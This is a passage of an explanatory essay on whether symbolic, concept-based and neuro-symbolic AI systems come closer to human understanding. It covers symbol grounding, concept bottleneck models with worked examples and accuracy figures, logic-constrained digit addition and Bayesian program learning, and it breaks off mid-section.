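# Do Symbolic or Concept-Based Representations Bring Machine Reasoning Closer to Human Understanding?

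## The claim and what it could mean

In artificial intelligence, a representation is the form in which a system holds information while it works on a problem. A chess program may store a position as a list of pieces and squares, while an image classifier turns a photograph into long lists of numbers. Researchers have disagreed for most of the field's history about which form a machine needs to reason as people do. Some favour symbols, which are discrete marks that a program combines by explicit rules, as in logic. Others favour concepts, which are units of meaning such as "bird" or "inside" that group things or situations, however the machine stores them. Both groups contrast their systems with ones that learn statistical patterns in pixels or words, and often say the difference brings a machine closer to human understanding.

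The positive half of the claim starts from psychology. In *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts*, Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu (2025) treat concepts as the building blocks of thought, which people combine into beliefs, desires and plans. A machine that can recombine concepts should therefore need less data and handle new situations better. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) share the premise but stress a different benefit, which is that people can see why a system made a decision when it traces back to well-defined concepts.

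The negative half is mostly about language models. A language model is a neural network (layers of simple units joined by adjustable numerical weights) that learns to predict the next piece of a text. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) treats such a model as a fixed function that takes the preceding stretch of text and returns probabilities for what comes next. On this view, output that looks like reasoning reflects statistical regularities and not a logical mechanism, so nothing guarantees its consistency. But the description fits any program that turns a bounded stretch of text into probabilities, including one with a theorem prover inside, so it leaves open what the function computes.

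Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue from a definition instead. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what the speaker intends by it, and understanding as recovering i from e. A system trained only on text sees expressions but never intents, so they argue that it has nothing from which to learn the relation between them. They imagine an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two castaways, learns to predict one castaway's replies and then takes that person's place. The octopus can manage small talk, but when the other castaway is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it doesn't know what a stick is.

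When Bender and Koller gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice in such cases, so the prediction of failure has not held up, and the argument now rests on the definition. It also applies only to systems that learn from text alone, not to models that also train on images. Some people still hold the strong form of the view. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) maintains that the models pick up patterns in how people describe the world, and that the people supply the meaning. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) disagrees, pointing to evidence that the internal vectors of language models map onto those of vision models closely enough to retrieve a visual concept from text. If so, text contains more information about the world than the octopus story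 assumes.

### One sentence in three forms

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes. It can be a common word, a fragment of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) gives a sample in which a model continues a text ending in "process of knowledge" with "acquisition, justification, and understanding", producing each word and comma as a separate token, one after another.

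The network turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but a simplified example might use three invented values for each word, such as (0.9, 0.7, 0.1) for "cats", (0.8, 0.9, 0.2) for "dogs" and (0.1, 0.2, 0.9) for "chase". The usual way to compare embeddings is cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In this example it is 0.98 for "cats" and "dogs" and 0.30 for "cats" and "chase". The embeddings therefore represent "cats" as more similar to "dogs" than to "chase", although the system contains no explicit rule to that effect.

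The table shows "cats chase dogs" in each form, beside the same words in reverse. The vector is the average of the three word embeddings, which is a crude way to represent a sentence.

| Form | cats chase dogs | dogs chase cats |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | cats, chase, dogs | dogs, chase, cats |
| Average embedding | (0.6, 0.6, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.6, 0.4) |
| Logical formula | ∃x ∃y (cat(x) ∧ dog(y) ∧ chases(x, y)) | ∃x ∃y (cat(x) ∧ dog(y) ∧ chases(y, x)) |

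The formula on the left means that there is an x and a y such that x is a cat, y is a dog, and x chases y. It preserves who chases whom, which the average loses. (Modern language models avoid this loss because they also encode each token's position.) But a formula must have one meaning, while the English sentence could mean either that some cats chase dogs or that cats in general do. The one in the table has the weaker meaning.

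The formula consists of symbols, but that doesn't settle whether it contains the concept "cat". Mao and colleagues treat a concept as a symbol that picks out part of the world. For example, "orange" picks out the set of orange objects, and "left" picks out all pairs of objects in which one is to the left of the other. Similarly, "chases" would pick out all pairs of a pursuer and the thing it pursues. The letters c-a-t don't determine what the symbol picks out. If a programmer replaced "cat" with "P17" throughout, the program would draw exactly the same conclusions.

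### Symbols, networks and the grounding problem

Newell and Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, set out the symbolic tradition's central hypothesis in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their 1975 Turing Award lecture. They described a symbol as a physical pattern that can be part of a larger expression. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can act on the object or behave in ways that depend on it. They hypothesized that such a symbol system has the "necessary and sufficient means" for general intelligence. This meant that anything intelligent will prove on analysis to be a symbol system, and that any symbol system of sufficient size can become intelligent. They presented this as an empirical claim that could turn out false, and they counted human psychology as evidence for it. Many of the mechanisms in their General Problem Solver came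 from records of people thinking aloud as they worked on problems.

In the same year, the philosopher Jerry Fodor revived the medieval idea that people think in an inner language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, a word of this language corresponds roughly to a concept. A thinker constructs the inner sentence "Moby Dick is a mammal" from "whales are mammals" and "Moby Dick is a whale". Much of the case for the theory rests on systematicity, which means that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This is what one would expect if thoughts have parts that can be rearranged.

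Connectionism, the ancestor of today's neural networks, instead described thinking as activity spreading through a web of weighted connections. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, proposed that the numbers in such a network stand for features finer than the concepts people consciously use. He explained that the units between input and output learn what to compute during training, without ever receiving target values, so designers do not assign these features.

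Also in 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn objected in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that connectionism does not require representations to have combinatorial structure. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs their argument, although a network could be systematic, one could just as well build a network that can represent John loving Mary but not Mary loving John, so the framework cannot explain why all the minds we find are systematic. Some connectionists replied that a vector can encode a sentence's structure in a recoverable form without containing its words as literal parts, as in Smolensky's tensor product representations.

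The argument so far favours symbols, but they also have a weakness, and Harnad (1990) gave the lasting account of it in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. He imagined someone having to learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains one string of unknown marks with others, so the learner never finds out what any of them refers to. A program that manipulates symbols by their shape alone is in the same position, and its symbols mean something only to the people who read them. Harnad added in a footnote that the whole of Chinese literature would help no more than the dictionary, which anticipated the dispute over language models by three decades.

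Harnad's proposed solution was to tie the elementary symbols to perception. A learner who can recognise horses and stripes by sight, and is then told that "zebra" means "horse" plus "stripes", can identify a zebra on first seeing one. The new symbol is connected to the world through the old ones. Harnad proposed using neural networks for recognition, since they can link names to things, and symbols for combining those names, which in his view networks do not do systematically. Neuro-symbolic systems, which pair a network with explicit logic, divide the work in much the same way. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues that Harnad's solution fails for symbols and does not help with the vectors inside language models either.

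People objected that symbolic programs lacked meaning before they made the same objection to next-token prediction. Until something connects the symbol to cats, a formula containing cat(x) is no better connected to them than an embedding is.

### Three senses of "closer to human understanding"

People who say a system is closer to human understanding may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

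The claim may mean that the machine shares human concepts, so it groups and relates things as people do. For example, it would group a chihuahua with wolves rather than guinea pigs, and link a photograph of a dog to the word "dog".

The claim may mean that the machine reaches its answers by the same rules people use and makes the same errors. Correct behaviour is weak evidence of shared rules. Harnad's example is a thermostat, which acts as if it followed the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees" although nothing in it represents that rule. The rules people use also may not be those of logic. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) notes that people's success on logical problems depends heavily on what the problems are about. A machine that always applied logic correctly would differ from people in this respect.

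Or they may mean legibility, which lets people follow, predict and correct what the machine does. Marconato and colleagues stress this benefit, which depends on the human reader as much as on the machine.

A made-up case shows how much these differ. Three programs classify photographs by whether a cat is chasing a dog. In the test set, every chase takes place on a lawn, every other scene is indoors, and the only animals are cats and dogs.

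- A neural network sorts animals much as people do, but it answers "yes" whenever it detects grass, and nobody can tell this from its millions of weights. It has shared concepts only.
- A rule-based program applies the test a person would give: one animal is a cat, the other is a dog, and the cat is running after the dog. But its stand-in for "cat" responds to any small animal and its stand-in for "dog" to any larger one, and the code labels them P17 and P18, so a reader cannot make out what the rule is about. It has shared rules only.
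- A pixel counter consists of one printed line: if more than a third of the picture is green, answer "yes". Anyone can follow, predict and correct it, and there is no cat in it anywhere. It has legibility only.

All three get every test photograph right. The network and the pixel counter would fail on a photograph of a chase down a corridor, and the rule-based program would fail on one of a rabbit running after a sheep. Real systems can fail in the same way. Marconato and colleagues describe a driving model that must stop for pedestrians or red lights. It can confuse the two and still stop correctly every time, an error they call a reasoning shortcut.

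None of the three senses covers inner experience. Harnad conceded that even a machine with the full range of human abilities, connected to the world as he proposed, might still lack subjective meaning. Experiments can address the three senses but not yet inner experience.

### Why it matters whether concepts agree

One reason to ask this question comes from research on value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue that people and machines must share concepts before they can share values. In their simplest example, an adult pours the same amount of juice into a short wide glass and a tall thin one while a young child watches. The child does not yet have the adult's concept of volume and believes that the tall glass has more juice. The adult and child may both want to divide the juice fairly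 but still disagree about what would be fair.

The machine cases are more serious. Rane and colleagues cite an image classifier that had learned to attach the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures, and an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian because, as they describe it, the system had no concept of someone crossing the road away from a crosswalk. An instruction to protect pedestrians won't reliably protect people whom the machine's concept of "pedestrian" leaves out.

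Fluent conversation also does not settle whether a chatbot's concepts agree with ours. Rane and colleagues borrow an argument from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "stage in the life of a rabbit", and all three meanings fit everything the linguist observes. People get round this difficulty because they have bodies and experiences in common, but they can assume far less about what they share with a chatbot.

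In this argument, shared concepts are necessary but not sufficient for shared values, since people who agree on what a pedestrian is still disagree about values. The argument also gives no special support to symbols. Rane and colleagues find it most promising to use ordinary neural networks that learn first from text and then from images or a robot's sensors. They also warn that if a language model places "man" and "king" in the same relation as "woman" and "queen", this suggests that it has recovered some human-like structure but does not guarantee that it uses those concepts as people do.

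## The case for building named concepts and logic into a model

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a radiologist who works with a program that grades arthritis in knee X-rays. She may want to know whether the program chose a severe grade because the gap between the bones looked too narrow. If she sees a bone spur that the program missed, she may want to know how the grade would change. An ordinary neural network goes straight from pixels to a grade, so she has nowhere to look up or enter such facts. If every decision passes through concepts that radiologists have named, she can read and correct the reasoning in her own vocabulary.

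Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that concepts have to be part of a model's training from the start, rather than used to explain an ordinary network afterwards. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect a concept from a network's internal numbers, but a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. Two networks with the same accuracy can also produce contradictory explanations for the same input. The researchers attribute both problems to ordinary training, which optimizes predictions without requiring the internal numbers to correspond to anything a person would recognise.

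The main argument for building named concepts and logic into a model is that they make it easier for people to follow how it reaches an answer. In some professions, the model can also use the same rules as the experts. Radiologists grade arthritis by looking for bone spurs and narrowed joints, so a model that computes the grade from those findings works in much the same way.

### How a concept bottleneck model works

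The model has two parts. An encoder g takes the input x, such as an image, and outputs k numbers, one for each named concept. A predictor f computes the answer from those k numbers alone. The whole model is f(g(x)), and the layer of k numbers is the bottleneck. Koh and colleagues build such a model by taking an existing image network, resizing one of its layers to k units, and adding a penalty when those units differ from the concept values that people have recorded.

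Each training example needs an input, its true concepts and its true answer. Training uses two losses, or measures of error to be reduced, one for the concepts and one for the answer. Koh and colleagues compare three ways to use these losses.

- Independent training fits g to predict the true concepts and, separately, fits f to predict the answer from the true concepts. The predictor never encounters the encoder's mistakes until someone uses the model.
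- Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to the concepts that g predicts, mistakes included.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimizing L(answer) + λ · L(concepts), where λ is a positive number that the designer chooses.

When λ is small, the model is close to an ordinary network, and its middle layer need not match the concepts. As λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training.

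### One correction, worked through

Suppose a photograph shows a song sparrow, which has a striped chest. The model must choose between that species and the chipping sparrow, which has a plain chest and a reddish cap. The encoder fails to detect the stripes. The predictor is linear, so it multiplies each concept value by a weight and adds the results. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Concept | Predicted value | Weight for song sparrow | Weight for chipping sparrow |
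|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | 0.1 | 4 | −2 |
| Reddish cap | 0.4 | −1 | 3 |
| Cone-shaped beak | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The song sparrow scores 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.9 = 0.9 and the chipping sparrow scores −0.2 + 1.2 + 0.9 = 1.9. Softmax, the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, gives the chipping sparrow 73% and the song sparrow 27%, so the model picks the wrong species.

A birdwatcher notices the stripes and changes the first value from 0.1 to 1. The predictor recomputes its scores, but the encoder does not run again. The new scores are 4.5 for the song sparrow and 0.1 for the chipping sparrow, which raise the song sparrow's probability to 99%.

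She could have worked out the effect beforehand. The value for "striped chest" rises by 0.9, so the song sparrow gains 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 and the chipping sparrow loses 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. Madsen and colleagues use the term "agreement" when an explanation predicts the effect of a change to the model. A bottleneck that adds up contributions in this way has this property exactly. Agreement does not guarantee that the number labelled "striped chest" responds to stripes, which is a separate condition in their account.

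### The first results

Koh and colleagues tested the design on two tasks. The first used 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten concepts and a four-level grade. The joint and sequential models had a root mean square error of 0.418 grades, against 0.441 for an ordinary network, so the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The sequential model also needed about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network.

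The second task was to identify 200 species in 11,788 bird photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The bottleneck reduced accuracy on this task. The ordinary network had an error rate of 17.5%, compared with 19.9% for the joint model and about 24% for the other two versions.

The researchers simulated an expert's corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded ones. On the X-rays, correcting only two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On the birds, they corrected related attributes together, such as all those for wing colour, and had to correct several of these groups to get a large gain. The independent models benefited most from full correction because their predictor had learned from true concept values, but on the X-rays they did slightly worse when no concepts were corrected.

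In a joint model for X-rays with λ at only 0.01, correcting the concepts to their true values made the grades slightly less accurate. Corrections also helped less when the X-ray predictor was linear, like the one in the sparrow example, and Koh and colleagues could not say why.

A last experiment tested for the kind of error made by the classifier that learned to associate "wolf" with snow. The researchers pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network had an error rate of 62.7%, compared with 48.2% for the joint model. Several species share an attribute such as black wings, so the attribute appears against many backgrounds in training and no single background reliably predicts it. An error rate of 48% is still poor, and Koh and colleagues caution that a different set of concepts might not help.

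### Where later models get their concepts

The original design needs people to label concepts, but very few real datasets include such labels, as Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring What Matters*. They propose testing the models on synthetic datasets. Others have automated the labelling.

Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, had the language model GPT-3 propose the concepts. They prompted it for 500 sentences about each class, for instance on what an axolotl looks like, and a second language model split the sentences into short phrases. They removed the class names, and an algorithm then selected up to 50 phrases per class, favouring those that matched images of only a few classes and avoiding repetition. CLIP, a network that maps images and texts to comparable embeddings, scored how well each phrase fitted an image, and a linear model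 predicted the class from the scores.

The baseline was a linear probe, here a linear classifier that works directly on CLIP's image embedding. With one labelled image per class, the bottleneck averaged 63.4% across 11 datasets and the probe 51.7%. With all the training data, the probe did better, averaging 87.4% to the bottleneck's 85.7%. Verbal knowledge about the classes evidently helps most when there are few images to learn from.

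The phrases vary in quality. Yang and colleagues asked annotators to pick out the images that a concept described, and on average the annotators picked only 24% of the images from the concept's own class, though this was partly because some images were low-resolution. One of the top concepts for a daisy was that it is named after a city, which a photograph can't show.

Other variants loosen the bottleneck. According to the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a strict bottleneck may discard useful information that the list of concepts doesn't cover. Some designers therefore add a side channel that carries unnamed information from the input to the answer. Koh and colleagues had already warned that if someone corrects "striped chest", the side channel may still carry its own evidence about the chest. Concept embedding models represent each concept by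 a vector instead of a single number, which leaves room for more detail than the name conveys.

Researchers have also given users more ways to correct a model. *Chat-CBM* (2025) replaces the numerical predictor with a language model that reads the concepts as words, so users can do more than adjust scores. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) ties each concept to a set of example images, or prototypes. The model detects "blue", for instance, when part of the picture resembles a prototype with that label. Users can inspect, relabel, delete or add prototypes.

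The sparrow correction fixed the answer for one photograph, but correcting a prototype affects every later image that resembles it. Colamonaco and colleagues tested this on pairs of coloured digits after corrupting some of the concept labels in the training data. Relabelling the faulty prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.8% to 97.8%.

### What the bottleneck costs in accuracy

Estimates of the accuracy lost by using a concept bottleneck range from almost nothing to 14 percentage points, depending on the task, the comparison network and how concepts are scored. Colamonaco and colleagues compared bottlenecks with a network that predicts the answer directly. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared them with a linear probe on the same image encoder. The table gives the share of correct answers.

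| Task | Without bottleneck | With bottleneck | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 82.5% | 80.1% | Koh and colleagues |
| 200 bird species | 64.5% | 63.6% | Colamonaco and colleagues |
| Celebrity faces | 84.7% | 84.0% | Colamonaco and colleagues |
| Average of 11 image datasets | 87.4% | 85.7% | Yang and colleagues |
| 100 ImageNet classes | 91.3% | 82.3% | Tapli and colleagues |
| 365 kinds of place | 47.3% | 33.6% | Tapli and colleagues |

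Tapli and colleagues recovered some of the loss by training the bottleneck to imitate the probe's outputs, which raised the last two results to 85.5% and 35.4%. Better components helped more. With the strongest image encoder they tried and the best of four concept-scoring models, the bottleneck reached 96.1% on the ImageNet classes, against 96.6% for the probe. *AnyBottle* (2026), which selects a small set of concepts automatically, also reports matching an unconstrained network on most of its six datasets. It came within two points of the network on two others and outperformed it on a set of flowers.

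Language models are a harder test, since no short list of concepts covers everything people write about. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model with a layer of named concepts just before its output. They used software to tag millions of documents and merged the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, mostly topics such as Mediterranean cuisine but also styles such as sarcasm. The score of each possible output token is the sum of the concepts' contributions plus a remainder that no named concept accounts for.

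Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. That comparison mixes the effect of the concept layer with the effect of less training. Smaller experiments separated the two by comparing models trained with and without the layer at a range of sizes. The layer caused a small performance penalty that stayed constant as training computation increased a thousandfold. However, the remainder lets some information bypass the named concepts, so these results measure the penalty for only a partial bottleneck.

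Equal accuracy is also weaker evidence than it seems. Tapli and colleagues point out that in many recent models both the encoder's last step and the predictor are linear. If e is the image embedding, the concept scores are A·e and the answer is B·A·e, where A and B are matrices. B·A is itself a single matrix, so the model can amount to an ordinary linear classifier whatever the concepts are called. When they replaced the concepts with random strings such as "hboxpfschan", accuracy still exceeded 85% on the ImageNet classes. After they added a non-linear step to the encoder, using irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 points.

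In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) gave classifiers only the attributes that annotators had recorded for each of the same bird photographs. The best classifier identified the species correctly 37.5% of the time, while the reported accuracy of widely used bottleneck models is above 70%. A single crowdworker labelled each photograph, so the records contain mistakes and 37.5% is not a strict upper limit. Still, the gap suggests that much of the bottleneck models' accuracy comes from information beyond what the concepts' names convey, a problem known as concept leakage.

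This objection applies less to the X-ray result, since radiologists assessed the concepts image by image. But the study that supplied the data recorded most of them only for patients whose arthritis reached a certain grade, and Koh and colleagues entered zeros for everyone else. A bottleneck that actually confined a model to its named concepts might therefore reduce accuracy more than the table suggests, at least on the bird images.

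### Replacing the learned predictor with logic

In a concept bottleneck model, people choose the concepts, but the model usually learns how to combine them, as it did with the sparrow weights. In a neuro-symbolic predictor, people also write down how to combine the concepts.

Marconato and colleagues describe the parts. A neural network, the concept extractor, computes p(c | x), the probability of each combination of concepts c given the input x. Prior knowledge K is a logical formula that relates concepts to answers. An inference layer computes p(y | c; K), the probability of answer y given the concepts and the formula. In the probabilistic version, the model adds up over every combination of concepts:

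p(y | x; K) = Σ p(y | c; K) · p(c | x)

When the concepts determine the answer, p(y | c; K) is 1 if y is the answer that follows from c under K and 0 otherwise. The sum is then the total probability of all combinations that lead to y.

The standard exercise is to add two handwritten digits. The input is a pair of images, the concepts are the digits c₁ and c₂, and K is the rule y = c₁ + c₂. Suppose the extractor gives the first image a 60% chance of being a 1 and a 40% chance of being a 7, and the second a 30% chance of being a 1 and a 70% chance of being a 7. The pair then has four possible readings.

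| First digit | Second digit | Probability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 8 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 14 |

Two readings give 8, so its probability is 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54, and the model answers 8.

The model can learn to read digits even if its training examples give only the sums. If the correct sum is 8, training increases the probability of every reading that adds up to 8, in proportion to how probable each already is. In this example, "1 and 7" receives 78% of the increase and "7 and 1" the other 22%. Most sums are ambiguous, but 0 can only come from two zeros and 18 only from two nines. Once the model has learned to recognize those digits, they can help it identify the others.

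*NeSyCat Torch* (2026) reports a system that learned to read single digits with about 97% accuracy without digit labels. After training on 3,000 pairs, it got 94.6% of new sums right, about what one would expect if it reads each digit correctly 97% of the time.

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) compared a system containing a logic program for addition with four versions that had a neural component in its place. The system with the program read 95.4% of digits correctly, while the other four read between 8.6% and 13.2%, which is roughly chance for ten digits. This shows that the rule for addition attaches the right names to the digits. It does not show that outside knowledge is necessary for learning from such indirect labels, as the paper concludes, because nothing ties the seventh output of a network without the rule to sevens,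 and the network could separate the digits perfectly under the wrong names. Training took 168 seconds with the logic program and 20 to 22 without it.

The addition rule should matter more as the numbers get longer. Two single digits have only 19 possible sums, but two four-digit numbers have 19,999, and a network that has to learn each sum from examples will have few or no examples of most of them. A model that already has the rule only needs to recognize the digits.

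A system that adds by logic also makes more errors on longer numbers, because one misread digit makes the sum wrong. If its digit reader is 99% accurate, the chance of reading all eight digits of two four-digit numbers correctly is 0.99⁸, or about 92%. But the decline is gradual and can be calculated in advance.

So the constraint should improve accuracy on this task, whereas the concept bottleneck usually reduced it somewhat. This is because the rules of addition are complete and certain, and there are no comparable rules for identifying a sparrow.

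### What the logic guarantees and what it assumes

The first guarantee is that answers comply with K. Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* with an alarm that should go off if there is a burglary or an earthquake. One network estimates the probability b of a burglary from video, and another estimates the probability e of an earthquake from a seismic sensor. The architecture includes the rule and uses it to calculate the probability of an alarm as b + (1 − b) · e, so there is no separate alarm network that could contradict the other two. If b is 0.3 and e is 0.5, the probability of an alarm is 0.65.

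Designers can also put the rule in the loss. They train a third network to predict the alarm directly and penalize it during training whenever its output conflicts with the rule. The finished model takes less computation to run because it doesn't need the logic, but it isn't guaranteed to follow the rule. Marconato and colleagues note that even a network with no violations in training may break the rule on new data. Both designs are called "neuro-symbolic", so users can't tell from the term alone whether a system can break its own rules.

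The second benefit is reuse. Someone who wants products instead of sums can change K to y = c₁ × c₂ without retraining the digit reader. For the pair of images above, the same four readings then give 7 with probability 0.54, 49 with 0.28 and 1 with 0.18. An ordinary network that had learned to output sums would need new examples to learn multiplication.

People already use the kind of rule in such a system and can read it, but the calculation around it is less familiar. It adds up the probabilities of every possible reading, whereas a person who can't tell a 1 from a 7 looks again or picks one. For large problems, even a computer can't compute that sum directly. The 112 yes-or-no bird attributes have about 5 × 10³³ combinations, so programs first rewrite the formula in a compact form. A small example is the alarm formula, which replaces a sum over four combinations of burglary and earthquake.

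All this assumes that the concepts are grounded correctly. The logic guarantees the step from concepts to answer, but not the step from image to concepts. If the extractor read every 1 as a 7 and every 7 as a 1, it would still give the right sum and product for the pair in the example, and would fail only on a pair such as two 1s. Marconato and colleagues stress that both reuse and interpretability depend on avoiding such reasoning shortcuts. A readable derivation would mislead people if it started from misread digits.

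One response is to take the concepts from a large model already trained on a great deal of human text and images, and leave only the rule to a program. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) tried this with the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash, on tasks that included working out how two people in a story are related and answering questions about pictures of simple objects. As the questions became more complex, accuracy stayed high when a program did the reasoning, but the language model fell behind when it reasoned step by step in words. Gemini 2.0 Flash is now an old model, so the gap may be a different size for current ones. A program can still apply its rule exactly at any length, provided someone knows the rule and can write it down.

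## The case that human concepts are themselves programs

In the systems described so far, people supplied the concepts, the rules or both. Many cognitive scientists think a machine could learn them from examples, as children do, if it represented each concept as a small program, because people's own concepts may take this form. *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* (Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the idea as a mental programming language, in which the concept "lift" could be a short program that combines CAUSE, GO and UP to mean roughly "cause to go up".

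The argument starts with people's ability to learn a concept from one or a few examples and then combine it freely with others. Programs have the properties this ability requires, and the lists of numbers inside neural networks seem to lack them, so a machine that learns programs should learn much as people do.

There is good evidence that people can learn concepts from few examples and combine them in new ways. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (Parab, 2026) cites experiments in which three-year-olds learned the meaning of a new word from one example. Anyone who knows about cows, zebras and the colour pink can also imagine a cow with pink zebra stripes. Programs can be reused and combined too, since a programmer can write a function once, name it and use it inside other functions. A program that makes random choices can produce many different instances of one concept.

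But programs can represent almost anything. Parab treats them as a superset of other structured representations, and a program can also compute anything that a neural network does. The claim that concepts are programs therefore predicts little until someone specifies the basic operations and explains how a learner finds the right combination of them. The claim also may not hold for every concept. Rule and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about how much of human knowledge consists of rules, and give the English past tense as an example.

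### Learning a character from one drawing

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, worked out the details for handwritten characters. They collected drawings of 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems and recorded the pen strokes as well as the images. Their model, Bayesian Program Learning, represents each character as a program for drawing it. It can invent a new character in four steps:

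1. It picks the number of strokes and the number of movements in each stroke.
2. It picks each movement from a library of basic pen movements, with probabilities that depend on the previous movement.
3. It picks a starting point for each stroke, which may be at the beginning or end of an earlier stroke, somewhere along it, or separate from it.
4. To write the character, it runs this program with small random changes to the movements, position and overall shape, and converts the result to pixels.

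The joint probability of a character's program ψ, one act of drawing it θ and the resulting image I is P(ψ) · P(θ | ψ) · P(I | θ). The first factor is the prior, the probability of the program before the model has seen the image. It is high for programs that use common movements in common arrangements, which the model learned from 30 alphabets. The other two factors give the likelihood, which measures how well the program accounts for the image.

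For recognition, the model works backward from an image, searching for programs that have a high prior probability and could have produced it. It then measures how well those programs account for a second image.

In the main test, people and models were given one image of an unfamiliar character and had to find another drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. The table compares their results with those of two versions of a convolutional network, a standard design for recognizing images.

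| Learner | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 95% |
| People | 4.5% |
| Bayesian Program Learning | 3.3% |
| Bayesian Program Learning with only one stroke per character | 14.0% |
| Convolutional network | 13.5% |
| Convolutional network optimized for this task | 8.0% |

The one-stroke version still represents characters as programs, but it did no better than the ordinary network, so the full model's advantage evidently came from building characters out of reusable parts. The full model kept that advantage with five training alphabets instead of 30. Its error rate was still only about 4%, while the ordinary network's rose to more than 22%.

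Lake and colleagues then showed judges nine people's drawings of a new character beside nine by the model, and asked which set came from the machine. The judges were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and only three of 48 did reliably better than chance. Accuracy was 59% when judges watched films of a person and the model drawing the same character. Randomizing the model's stroke order and direction raised it to 71%, so the model had learned something about how people draw as well as what their drawings look like.

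The model did have an advantage over the networks, because it learned from recorded pen strokes rather than images and its designers had built in the knowledge that characters consist of strokes. It also does not capture things that people notice, such as symmetry and the fact that the bar across a 7 is optional. The experiment shows that a learner with the right parts can learn a character from one example, but not how anyone acquires those parts.

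### Choosing between two rules

A learner can use the same method to choose between rules. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing data D as

p(H | D) ∝ p(D | H) · p(H)

where p(H) is the prior and p(D | H) is the likelihood. If the prior is lower for longer programs, the learner has to balance simplicity against fit.

Suppose a hidden rule turns [2, 5, 9, 1] into [2, 5, 9]. Rule A, "keep the first three numbers", and Rule B, "keep the first three numbers, then replace the second with a 5", both fit this example. Suppose also that each operation or number in a rule divides the rule's prior probability by ten. Rule A has two (keep, 3), so its prior is 1/100. Rule B has five (keep, 3, replace, 2, 5), so its prior is 1/100,000. The odds are therefore 1,000 to 1 in favour of Rule A.

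The next example turns [7, 3, 8, 4] into [7, 5, 8], as Rule B predicts. Rule A predicts [7, 3, 8], so it can be right only if the example contains an error. If such errors occur once in a million examples, the odds of A against B become 1,000 × 1/1,000,000, or 1,000 to 1 in favour of B. If they occur once in a hundred, A is still favoured by 10 to 1, and B becomes more likely only after another such example. A learner of this kind will adopt a simple rule after one example but need more evidence for a complicated one.

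### How people and programs learn rules for lists

Rule and colleagues tested 389 people on rules like these. For each rule, participants saw 11 lists one at a time, typed the output they expected and then saw the correct one. Nearly everyone learned the rule that turns [1, 3, 9, 7] into [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7] after at most three examples. About half never learned a rule that returns the list's third, second and first numbers, then a 4, then the list's fifth and seventh numbers.

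People got 52% of outputs right on average across the 100 rules analyzed, and averages for individual rules ranged from 4% to 87%. Programming experience made little difference. Participants who reported none averaged 49%, and those who reported substantial experience averaged 53%.

Most program learners did badly here, so learning programs is not enough to learn as people do. The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length, and two systems that searched through them exhaustively did no better than the bottom quarter of people. One of them took more than a billion search steps for each list.

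Rule and colleagues propose that people narrow the search with metaprograms, which are programs that revise other programs. Their model, MPL, has eight operations for this. It can learn the doubling rule, F, with three of them:

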